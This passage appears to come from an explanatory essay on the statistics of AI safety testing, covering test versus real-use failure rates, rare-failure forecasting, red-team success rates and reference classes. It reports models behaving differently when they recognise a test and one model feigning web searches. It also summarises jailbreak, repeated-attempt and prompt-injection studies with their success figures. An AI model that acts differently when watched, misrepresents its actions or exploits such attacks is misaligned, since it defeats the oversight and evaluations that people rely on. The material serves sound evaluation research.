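| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 |

The two columns have different denominators. A test percentage is a share of difficult prompts on that topic, while a real-use rate is a share of all responses, including those about recipes and homework. The real-use rate depends on how often people raise a topic as well as how often the model fails on it, so we can't divide one column by the other to find out how much harder the test is.

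But the comparison does show that the test results don't rank problems by how common they are in real use. The test failure rate for violence is about 2.5 times that for sexual content, yet in real use unsafe sexual responses are eight times as common as unsafe violent ones. The model had no recorded failures on the test for non-violent wrongdoing, but in real conversations it produced about 114 unsafe responses of that kind per million.

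The test failure rate can even move in the opposite direction to the rate in real use. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the test failure rate for sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real use rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. Across all nine topics and three changes of model, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The test predicted the direction correctly in seven of them. Three of the six errors concerned extremism, where every model had a test failure rate of zero, so the test gave no direction. Without those three, the test was right in seven of ten cases, which is better but still not reliable.

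Williams and colleagues proposed a different test, deployment simulation. They take real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. The prompts therefore have the same mix as recent real use. This method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases, and its predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

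The simulation also badly underestimated one form of misbehaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The predicted rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, more than to changes in what users asked. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better where rates had changed substantially, which is where a forecast is most useful.

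The mix of traffic also keeps changing after release. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI's updates to the system prompt. An interval based on March traffic may describe June's failure rate poorly even if the model is the same.

The sample also leaves out some real use: business customers, software that uses the API, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. A hospital that builds its own service on the API can't assume that ChatGPT's rates apply to its patients.

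### How a large sample can be precisely wrong

Survey statisticians have studied what happens when nobody draws the sample at random. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of a sample average is always the product of three numbers:

sample average − population average = ρ × √( (1 − f)/f ) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population that is in the sample, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the outcome. For failure rates, ρ is positive if prompts that cause failures are more likely than other prompts to be in the test.

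To prove the formula, let R be 1 for prompts in the test and 0 for the rest, and let G be 1 for prompts that produce a failure and 0 for the rest. If E means an average over the whole population, the failure rate in the test is E(RG)/E(R). Subtracting the population's failure rate, E(G), leaves the covariance of R and G divided by E(R). The covariance equals ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and E(R) is f, which gives the formula. Because this is algebra, it holds for every sample, however it was collected, if the recorded outcomes are correct.

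Random sampling works because it makes ρ small, typically about 1/√N for a population of N. When the sample is a small part of the population, N cancels and the typical error is σ/√n. Without random sampling, ρ can be larger, and in a large population even a slight tendency to select failures can produce an error many times the standard error.

Suppose users send the invented model a million harmful requests, of which 1% are disguised, so the failure rate is 2.6%. If an evaluator tests 200 of these requests and half of the 200 are disguised, the expected failure rate in her test is 31%. Meng's formula gives a correlation of only about 0.025 between whether a request is in her test and whether it causes a failure.

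We can also ask how many truly random draws would be as accurate as a biased sample. Setting the squared error equal to σ²/n gives

equivalent random sample ≈ f / ( (1 − f)ρ² ).

Meng used survey data on the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. At that ρ, a sample of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, is only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

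Statisticians could check large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination unusually well, because US authorities also counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, examined three surveys. The largest recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week. In May 2021 it estimated that 70% of adults had received at least one dose (Harvard, 2021), when the official figure was 53%. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points for a survey that size, so the actual error was more than 80 times the margin.

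A US Census Bureau survey of about 75,000 people produced an estimate that was 14 points too high. The smallest survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had about 1,000 respondents per round, but its organisers recruited them by post from a list of home addresses and gave tablets to those without internet access. Its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey in April 2021 was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A random sample of nine people has a standard error of about 17 points.

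Later studies found similar errors elsewhere. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and found statistically significant errors in 29, most of them overestimates. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that the larger of two Indian surveys, with about nine times as many respondents, had the larger average error.

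Meng named this the big data paradox. *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a discussion on a statistics blog, points out that it arises only because the error bars reflect sampling error alone. But nobody can calculate the total error without an independent count to compare with. For AI models, the closest equivalent to such a count is real traffic, which mostly only the developers have.

An evaluator who reweights her results to match the real prompt mix can still get the wrong failure rate. The Census Bureau similarly adjusted its survey results for education and race, which are both related to vaccination, but its estimate of the vaccination rate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Within each group, the people who answered were presumably more likely to be vaccinated than those who didn't. An evaluator's disguised prompts could likewise be cruder than the ones real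 attackers write. In that case, 60% is too low for real disguised requests, and knowing s won't help.

We also can't assume that a bias cancels when we compare two results. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. If a test becomes less representative between two versions of a model, part of the apparent change in safety comes from the test.

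### The worst prompts in a large deployment

Even if the test prompts have exactly the right mix, the average failure rate doesn't show how failures are spread across prompts. Suppose models A and B both fail on one response in 100,000. Model A has the same chance of failing on every prompt, while model B always fails on one prompt in 100,000 and never on any other. A random test of 1,000 prompts will find no failures 99% of the time for either model, and a million random prompts will produce about ten failures from each. But anyone who discovers one of model B's bad prompts can get an unsafe response whenever they like.

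Princeton's comment points out that an average doesn't show whether an agent always fails on the same identifiable tasks or fails unpredictably. Known weak points are easier for developers to fix, but also for attackers to exploit. The comment also asks evaluators to report how severe the failures are, because one deleted database may matter more than many badly formatted answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast the worst prompts in a deployment from a much smaller test. They start by estimating, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. Many prompts that look harmless after one run have a small but measurable p. The forecast then takes three steps:

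1. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line that relates ψ to the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring at least that high.
3. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of prompts in the deployment, and convert the score at that point back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample does. Suppose the worst prompt in 1,000 has a p of 0.1%, and the line has a slope of −3. Multiplying the number of prompts by 100 then divides −log p by the cube root of 100, which is about 4.6. The worst prompt in 100,000 would have a p of about 23%. A test of 1,000 prompts, run once each, would probably not reveal this.

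To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their versions before safety training. Here p was the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate.

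The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must typically have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they give the developer false reassurance.

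Those enormous factors usually reflect small absolute errors, because the probability of one exact sentence is usually minute. The average absolute error was below two percentage points. In a smaller experiment with a more realistic outcome, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt and measured the share that contained a keyword from the harmful instructions. The typical error was a factor of about 1.5, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to investigate further, but they are much less reliable than a 95% guarantee.

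The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same population, so it accounts for a larger number of prompts but not for a change in their mix. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adjust their prompts to the model. Their simulated deployments had at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, whereas a popular model receives billions.

Even simulations of real use can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among a million simulated ones; the chance is about 10%.

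### When the model recognises the test

An evaluator always knows which prompts are hers, so test prompts are, in Fisher's terms, a recognisable subset of everything the model receives. This would be harmless if the model responded to them as it does to similar prompts from real users, but a model that can distinguish the two might respond differently.

Several studies have measured how well models can tell tests from real use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from both. The models did much better than chance, although *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the user seemed to have a genuine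 need, and calculated how often it ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 76% and 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

Li and colleagues caution that the result depends strongly on which model wrote the real transcripts, because every judge rated some models' writing as more test-like than others'. They also asked the models directly, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

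Williams and colleagues found that, when asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. Without being asked, the model wrote about being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of its responses in alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations.

Whether recognition changes behaviour is harder to establish. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The two other openly available models showed a difference in the same direction. But the episodes may have differed in other ways. An especially blatant hazard, for example, could make a model both more likely to suspect a test and more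 careful. *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes overall. In one episode, the model reasoned that the test probably required it to carry out the unsafe instruction, then did so.

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give stronger evidence about cause. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding thoughts about being tested reduced it. However, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that a reasoning model's remarks about being tested make little difference to its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Searching a model's reasoning for mentions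 of a test may also miss part of the effect. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models which learned about evaluations in training may behave more safely even when they never mention one.

The effect on an interval could be large. Suppose a model fails on 2% of the harmful prompts it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real use. Suppose also that it classifies 99% of test prompts and 5% of real prompts as tests. Its failure rate would be about 2.1% in the test and 9.6% in real use, even if users sent exactly the same requests as the testers. Post-stratification would help little, because a test of 200 prompts would include only about two that the model classified as real use.

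Evaluators can instead try to make tests harder to recognise. In deployment simulation, which takes its prompts from real conversations, GPT-5.2 recognised or discussed a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. Agents are harder to test this way because the evaluator must also imitate the files and services they work with. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate these for OpenAI's internal programming work, then asked another model to pick the real transcript from pairs of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated transcript 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% after the researchers gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool use. Guessing would give 50%.

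## What population does a red-team success rate describe?

In most of the tests so far, someone chose all the prompts before the model answered any. A red team often reads the response to one prompt before choosing the next. Fisher's first requirement was a well-defined reference set. The prompts a red team happened to try don't form one, because a more skilful or patient team would have tried others. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a test which deliberately seeks out difficult cases can't estimate average performance.

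### Goals, conditions and a success rule

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate estimates something only once the evaluator has specified a threat model. Their version has three parts:

- a distribution of harmful goals, from which the tested goals are a sample;
- the conditions, such as what the attacker knows and what resources it has;
- a rule for what counts as success.

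The evaluator must also decide how to combine several attempts at one goal. Many studies count a goal as achieved if any attempt works. The success rate then estimates the probability that this attacker, under these conditions, achieves a goal drawn at random.

Drawing goals at random gives the interval a reference set, even when the attacker adapts. Suppose an evaluator draws 100 goals at random, and an automated attacker makes up to 50 attempts at each. The attacker can learn from its failures within a goal but starts afresh on the next, so the 100 outcomes are independent and the binomial model holds. If the attacker achieves 40 goals, the 95% Wilson interval is 31% to 50%. The sample size is the 100 goals, not the thousands of attempts. If the attacker carried lessons from one goal to the next, the outcomes would no longer be independent.

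The prompts in a red-team test may not request the harm that the success rate is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of attacks. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that only one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high success rate on these prompts is weak evidence of how often the model breaks the policy.

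### One response against 392

Their main case study is an earlier paper that compared two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The paper reported success rates of 89% for its own new method and 31% for the older one. But the new method collected 392 responses to each prompt, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. The older method got one final response per prompt.

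If a single response has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe response in 392 is

1 − 0.99³⁹² = 98%.

The new method may still be better, but the 89% and 31% rates measure different things. A confidence interval would show how precisely each rate was estimated, without making the two comparable.

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how much repetition achieves alone. They sent harmful prompts to Llama 2 7B Chat with no attack added, and took 50 responses to each at an unusually random setting. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In the large comparison, which allowed about 50 attempts per prompt, the best of 17 attack methods had reached 88% on this model and most had stayed below 60%. The judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that an attack is effective after 50 attempts should first show that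 it succeeds more often than sending the unmodified prompt 50 times.

Another experiment varied the randomness of the model's responses. The average success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with randomness. More randomness changed the spread of success rates across prompts by making many vulnerable prompts less likely to succeed and giving some that had almost never succeeded a small chance.

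### Many attempts at the same prompt

If every attempt at a prompt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. Suppose half the prompts never fail and the other half fail 4% of the time, so the failure rate for single attempts is 2%. After 100 attempts at each prompt, the expected share with at least one failure is

½ × 0 + ½ × (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰) = 49%.

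If every prompt failed 2% of the time, the share of prompts that fail at least once in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%. If failure rates vary between prompts but still average 2%, the share is always lower, because extra attempts add nothing on prompts that have already failed or never will. We therefore can't convert a confidence interval for the single-attempt rate into one for 100 attempts without knowing how failure rates vary between prompts.

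Published results show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% of the time in 100.

VentureBeat reports red-team success rates for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen: 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% within 200 with extra safeguards. If Anthropic used 14 scenarios, as it later did for Opus 5, then attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios without the extra safeguards and eight with them. The 95% Wilson interval for 11 out of 14 is 52% to 92%, despite the allowance of up to 200 attempts per scenario.

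### The beta model

Nobody can afford to make every attempt that a determined attacker might. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the result of many attempts from a smaller number. Their method, SABER, assumes that the single-attempt success probabilities of different prompts follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. Averaging (1 − p)ᴺ over that distribution gives

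share of prompts with a success in N attempts = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. For large N, the share with no success shrinks in proportion to N to the power −α. So if Sₙ is the share with a success after n attempts, the prediction for a larger number N is

1 − (1 − Sₙ) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if α = 0.4 and 70% of prompts have succeeded after 100 attempts, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.3 × 0.1^0.4 = 88%.

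Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as exact, had an average error of 12.04 points. It therefore predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

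In half of the 12 combinations, the true rate was above 97%, which left little room for error. In the other six, SABER's average error was about 2.5 points, compared with 17 for the simpler method. The largest error was six points, when SABER predicted 82.5% and the true rate was 88.6%.

The number of attempts also changed which attack looked stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than the other after one attempt but a higher rate after 15. After 1,000 attempts, its rate was 93% and the other's was 75%, according to one of the judges.

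SABER's confidence interval allows for uncertainty in α but treats Sₙ as exact. If the prompts are a sample from a larger population, an Sₙ of 70% on 159 prompts has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. The interval is therefore better suited to these prompts than to harmful requests in general. Feng and colleagues also caution that α and β may change with the mix of prompts.

### Prompts that may never fail

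Predictions for many attempts depend almost entirely on the prompts with success probabilities close to zero. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) also use a beta model in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They note that distinguishing a prompt with a 25% chance of success from one with a 75% chance has little value, because both will almost certainly succeed within a few dozen attempts. They therefore recommend devoting more of the testing budget to the prompts that have been hardest to break.

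The data are also least informative about those prompts. After 100 attempts with no success, the one-sided 95% upper limit on a prompt's success probability is 3%. If the probability were 3%, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly produce at least one success, but if it were zero, even a million would produce none. The beta distribution rules out a probability of exactly zero by assumption.

In the example where half the prompts never fail, a beta distribution with the same mean and variance (α = 0.96, β = 47.04) predicts that 95% of prompts will have failed at least once after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 50%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports the same problem in real data. Some goals succeeded on nearly every attempt, and many never succeeded in 100 attempts. A single beta distribution could not fit both groups, so the study added a separate share of goals with zero probability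 of success. It reports that the assumed distribution broke down even then. An evaluator can't tell from 100 attempts which goals are impossible, whichever distribution they choose.

Both beta models also assume that attempts at a prompt are independent and equally likely to succeed. Kazdan and colleagues say this excludes attackers who change their approach after seeing a response. For those attackers, the evaluator has to measure success at the budget she cares about or accept that the extrapolation may be too low.

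### Rankings that depend on the protocol

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attack methods on 50 harmful requests and three open models. One type of attack had the highest success rate (96.0%) when the judge searched for refusal phrases, and the lowest (2.7%) when an AI judge looked for specific and convincing help. Many of the responses it produced neither refused nor answered the request.

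The success rates also depended on how many attempts each method had. On the model Vicuna, a method that rewrites requests achieved 64% of the goals, against 32% for another method, DeepInception. The rewriting method had run five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had one response per goal. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the rewriting method to one search and gave DeepInception five responses, the rewriting method's rate fell to 16% and DeepInception's rose to 66%.

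They ran the full experiment only once, so they don't claim statistical significance. But if we treat the requests as independent, both gaps are more than three times their standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the reversal. The experiment can't show how much of the change came from the number of responses and how much from having fewer starting points, because both changed together.

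They also sent the 50 requests to Llama 2 7B unchanged. With one response per request, none of the three judges found a success. With 100 responses per request, the share of requests with at least one success was 100% according to the phrase search, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to the AI judge. One researcher's informal reading gave about 42%.

The results for one response per request and for 100 are compatible. No failures in 50 requests gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 5.8% on the single-attempt failure rate. A rate of 0.7% per attempt, the same for every request, would produce at least one failure on about half the requests within 100 attempts. Reading the first result as "this model refuses these requests" would apply a single-attempt rate to users who can ask again.

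### Attacks kept because they worked

In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate depends heavily on the denominator. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. After seeing a response, a participant could submit the attempt for judging. Participants submitted 67,634 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 12.8% of submissions and 3.2% of all attempts.

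The success rate is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The Wald margins are less than 0.1 percentage points for the first and about 0.3 for the second, so the two intervals don't overlap. Neither describes how often real attacks succeed, because participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually can't, and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results.

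Comparisons between the models are more credible. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers. Uneven effort probably doesn't explain this 17-fold gap, though it could explain a small one.

The organisers then built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks, all of which had succeeded in the competition. To see what this kind of selection does, suppose a team tries 1,000 attacks once each. Of these, 900 have a 1% chance of success and 100 have a 50% chance. On average 59 succeed, nine of the weak ones and 50 of the strong ones. If the team keeps only those 59 and runs them again on the same model, the expected success rate is

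(9 × 1% + 50 × 50%)/59 = 43%.

The original success rate was 5.9%, and the kept attacks had all succeeded. The model has not changed, but the drop from 100% to 43% could easily look like an improvement.

The same selection can favour newer models. A benchmark made from attacks that beat older models includes some that succeeded by luck. Because those attacks weren't selected for beating the new model, it may score better even if it is no safer. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, so improvements on them may also partly reflect this selection.

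Selection also occurs when evaluators try several versions of an attack and report only the best result. Suppose 20 versions have the same true success rate, and the evaluator tests each on its own sample of goals. Each 95% interval has about a 2.5% chance of lying entirely above the true rate, so the interval for the best version contains that rate only about 60% of the time (0.975²⁰ ≈ 0.60). *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) also found that other versions of the same attack succeeded on prompts that the best one missed. A developer who defends only against the reported version may therefore leave those prompts exposed.

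### What conditional inference can repair

Statisticians have methods for questions chosen after looking at the data. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, argue that an interval for the winning candidate should have its nominal coverage among the samples in which that candidate wins. This is Fisher's condition applied to one visible feature, the identity of the winner. They trace the approach to Olshen's 1973 work on Scheffé's method.

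In one of their simulations, one candidate is truly better than the rest. The usual 90% intervals contained the winner's true value in 85% of samples overall, but never when the wrong candidate won. Widening the intervals to allow for the number of candidates raised coverage to 98% overall, but only to 81% when the wrong candidate won. An evaluator who picked the wrong attack as the strongest would also be most likely to overstate its success rate.

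One remedy is to calculate how the winner's result varies among samples in which it wins. This requires a written selection rule, and a red team that followed its hunches doesn't have one. The resulting interval can also be extremely wide if the winner barely beat the runner-up, and for some problems its expected width is infinite.

Sample splitting is simpler. The team develops its attack on one set of goals, finalizes every detail, then tests it on new goals drawn at random. It can experiment freely in the first stage without keeping records, because the second set of results doesn't affect the choice of attack. The drawback is that the first set doesn't contribute to the final estimate.

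Neither remedy can recover the original success rate from a collection of successful attacks if nobody recorded the failures. They also cannot turn a hand-picked list of goals into a random sample, or account for attacks the team never thought of.

### Stopping at the first success

Testers often move on to a new goal as soon as an attack works. If they divide one success by the number of attempts it took, the answer is too high on average. For a goal with a success probability p, the expected value of this ratio is

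−p ln(p)/(1 − p),

which is 8% when p is 2%. The ratio is 100% whenever the first attempt happens to work, and later successes don't fully balance this out.

Pooling all the attempts can cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose half the goals have a 50% chance of success per attempt, half have a 1% chance, and testers attempt each goal until they succeed. The easy goals take two attempts on average and the hard ones take 100, so the pooled rate is about 2 successes in 102 attempts, or 2%. The average single-attempt rate across goals is 25.5%. The pooled rate is much lower because almost all the attempts are on hard goals.

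It is better to report the share of goals achieved within one attempt, two attempts and so on. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) does this with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use for survival times. At attempt k, let nₖ be the number of goals still under test and dₖ the number achieved at that attempt. The estimated share still unachieved after s attempts is

(1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₛ/nₛ).

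The method can handle goals that testers abandoned at different points, but only if they stopped for reasons unrelated to the goals' difficulty. If they gave up early on goals that looked hopeless, the estimate of the attacker's success will be too high.

An evaluator may also choose when to end the whole test. If she recalculates her 95% interval after every response and stops once it supports the answer she wants, its coverage will be below 95%. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a formula meant to remain valid however she decides to stop. With 200 prompts its margin is about 12 points, compared with 6.4 for the Wilson interval around 31%. But the formula allows a 5%/k chance of error at the kth doubling of the sample size, and these chances add up without limit. A cruder formula avoids this by allowing 5%/(n(n + 1)) at the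 nth response, which adds up to exactly 5%:

margin = √[ ln( 2n(n + 1)/0.05 ) / (2n) ].

With 200 prompts this gives 18.9 points. The evaluator can now stop whenever she likes, but her interval is about three times as wide. The formula corrects for her choice of when to stop but not for searching for prompts, so she still has to draw them at random.

### A bet that the model has a weakness

Zhou and colleagues let the auditor search as well, by having her test a claim rather than estimate a rate. One such claim is "the model fails on at most 10% of prompts of any kind that makes up at least 1% of use." Their method is a betting game much like Paula's.

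The auditor starts with $1. Before each round she chooses a kind of prompt, using everything she has learned so far, and draws one prompt of that kind at random. In a simple version of the game, a failure multiplies her money by 5 and a safe response multiplies it by 5/9. These numbers compare how likely each result is if the failure rate is 50% with how likely it is at 10%. If the claim is true, her money is expected to grow by a factor of at most

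10% × 5 + 90% × 5/9 = 1.

She therefore can't expect to make a profit, and her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, whichever kinds she picks and whenever she stops. Three failures in six prompts would bring her to $21.43, enough to reject the claim at the 5% level. Zhou and colleagues report that their tests sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

The audit still has a reference set, because each prompt must be a random draw from the kind the auditor chose. A prompt that she writes by hand to defeat the model doesn't qualify. If she fails to make money, she has learned mainly about her own strategy. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing such an audit shows the model to be robust only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a weakness whenever one exists.

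### Proof that a failure exists

Many red teams would reply that they want to show that a failure is possible, so that the developer can fix it, and never meant to estimate a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues agree that their criticism doesn't apply to red-teaming used as an "existence proof". One real failure refutes the claim that the model never fails in that way, however the team found it and however many attempts it took, so the team doesn't need a confidence interval.

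The team does need to show that the failure is real. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, if a procedure has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model can produce the harmful output by about 100.

The defence doesn't extend to a red team that finds nothing. After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The strength of such a result as evidence depends on how well the team distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. If its campaigns succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, finding nothing divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If they instead succeed against 85% of safe models, the odds fall by only a third. The success rate against unsafe models is the same in both cases, so a red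 team that presents finding nothing as evidence of safety should also report how its methods perform on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

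## Which subsets deserve an interval of their own?

A critic could divide the plain and disguised prompts further, by language, topic, length and every combination of them. If the overall rate of 31% is wrong for a disguised prompt, the 60% rate for disguised prompts could be just as wrong for a disguised prompt in Hindi. If the critic continues until each group holds a single prompt, Fisher's condition would seem to rule out every probability.

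### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn, whose *The Logic of Chance* first appeared in 1866, imagined that living in Madeira harms nine English people in ten but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, belongs to both groups, so whether a doctor should send him to Madeira depends on which group the doctor uses.

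Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of probability, proposed using the "narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". This rule gives a clear answer when one class contains the other. If an evaluator has results for 200 prompts, 100 of them disguised, the rule is to apply the results for those 100 to a new disguised prompt. The rule doesn't settle John Smith's case, because neither of his classes lies inside the other. Reichenbach accepted that the two known frequencies don't determine the frequency among English people with tuberculosis, and recommended looking for more people who belong to both groups.

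Safety results can leave the same gap. Suppose a model fails on 5% of Hindi prompts and 60% of disguised prompts, that one Hindi prompt in twenty is disguised, and that few of the disguised prompts are in Hindi. The failure rate on disguised Hindi prompts could then be anything from 0%, if none of the Hindi failures come from disguised prompts, to 100%, if all of them do. Only a test of disguised Hindi prompts can determine the rate.

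Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects the frequency definition of probability and its main rivals, including those based on logic, physical tendencies and personal belief. His remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic. On this view, a prompt has a failure probability only given some description of it, so 31%, 60% and the unknown rate for disguised Hindi prompts can all be correct. An evaluator still has to decide which description to act on.

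She can't avoid the problem by using every description at once. Ole Barndorff-Nielsen and David Cox warned in a 1994 book that each individual would then become "not only unique, but also uninformative about other individuals" (quoted in Battey, 2025, *Confidence sets of models and some inferential separations*).

### Relevance against robustness

Reichenbach's rule does not specify how reliable the statistics must be. Liu and Meng (2015), in *There is Individualized Treatment. Why Not Individualized Inference?*, turn this question into a calculation. Their example is a doctor who must predict how a 50-year-old patient, Mr Payne, will respond to a new drug. If she averages over everyone in the clinical trial, she includes a 12-year-old girl whose response is a poor guide to his. If she uses only patients who match him in every respect, she may have two patients or none.

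Each extra feature that she matches on has a benefit and a cost. For failure rates they are:

gain in relevance = average of (rate in the narrow group − rate in the wide group)²

loss in robustness = sampling variance of the narrow estimate − sampling variance of the wide estimate.

The narrower group gives better predictions on average if the gain is larger than the loss. With unlimited data the loss would be zero, so more matching could never make predictions worse on average.

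Suppose a test has 20 categories with 50 prompts each, and the overall failure rate is 2%. An estimate from one category has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for the estimate from all 1,000 prompts. Unless the true failure rates of the categories have a standard deviation of more than about 1.9 points, the overall 2% is usually a better guide to a category than the category's own results.

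The invented model, by contrast, has 100 prompts of each kind, and each kind's failure rate is 29 percentage points from the average, so the gain is about 130 times the loss.

Partial pooling is a middle option that gives each category a weighted compromise between its own results and those of the other categories. But the evaluator has to use the same limited data to estimate the gain, and with 50 prompts per category her estimate will be rough. Liu and Meng call the right amount of matching the "Holy Grail of statistical inference" and doubt that one answer could suit every problem.

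Battey separates two decisions that are easy to confuse. The evaluator first chooses which features to include in her model, such as disguise or language. She then decides what to hold fixed when she calculates coverage, such as the number of disguised prompts. The theory of ancillary statistics can help with the second decision, but it is much less help with the first, which depends on what she knows about language models and the people who use them.

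### Poor coverage on a subset is not enough

A critic who wants to discredit an interval can always look for a group of tests in which it does badly, so Casella's caution about sensible reference sets applies. For example, readers can recognise the tests of the invented model that produce 75 or more failures in 200 prompts, and the 95% Wilson interval misses the true failure rate of 31% in every one of them.

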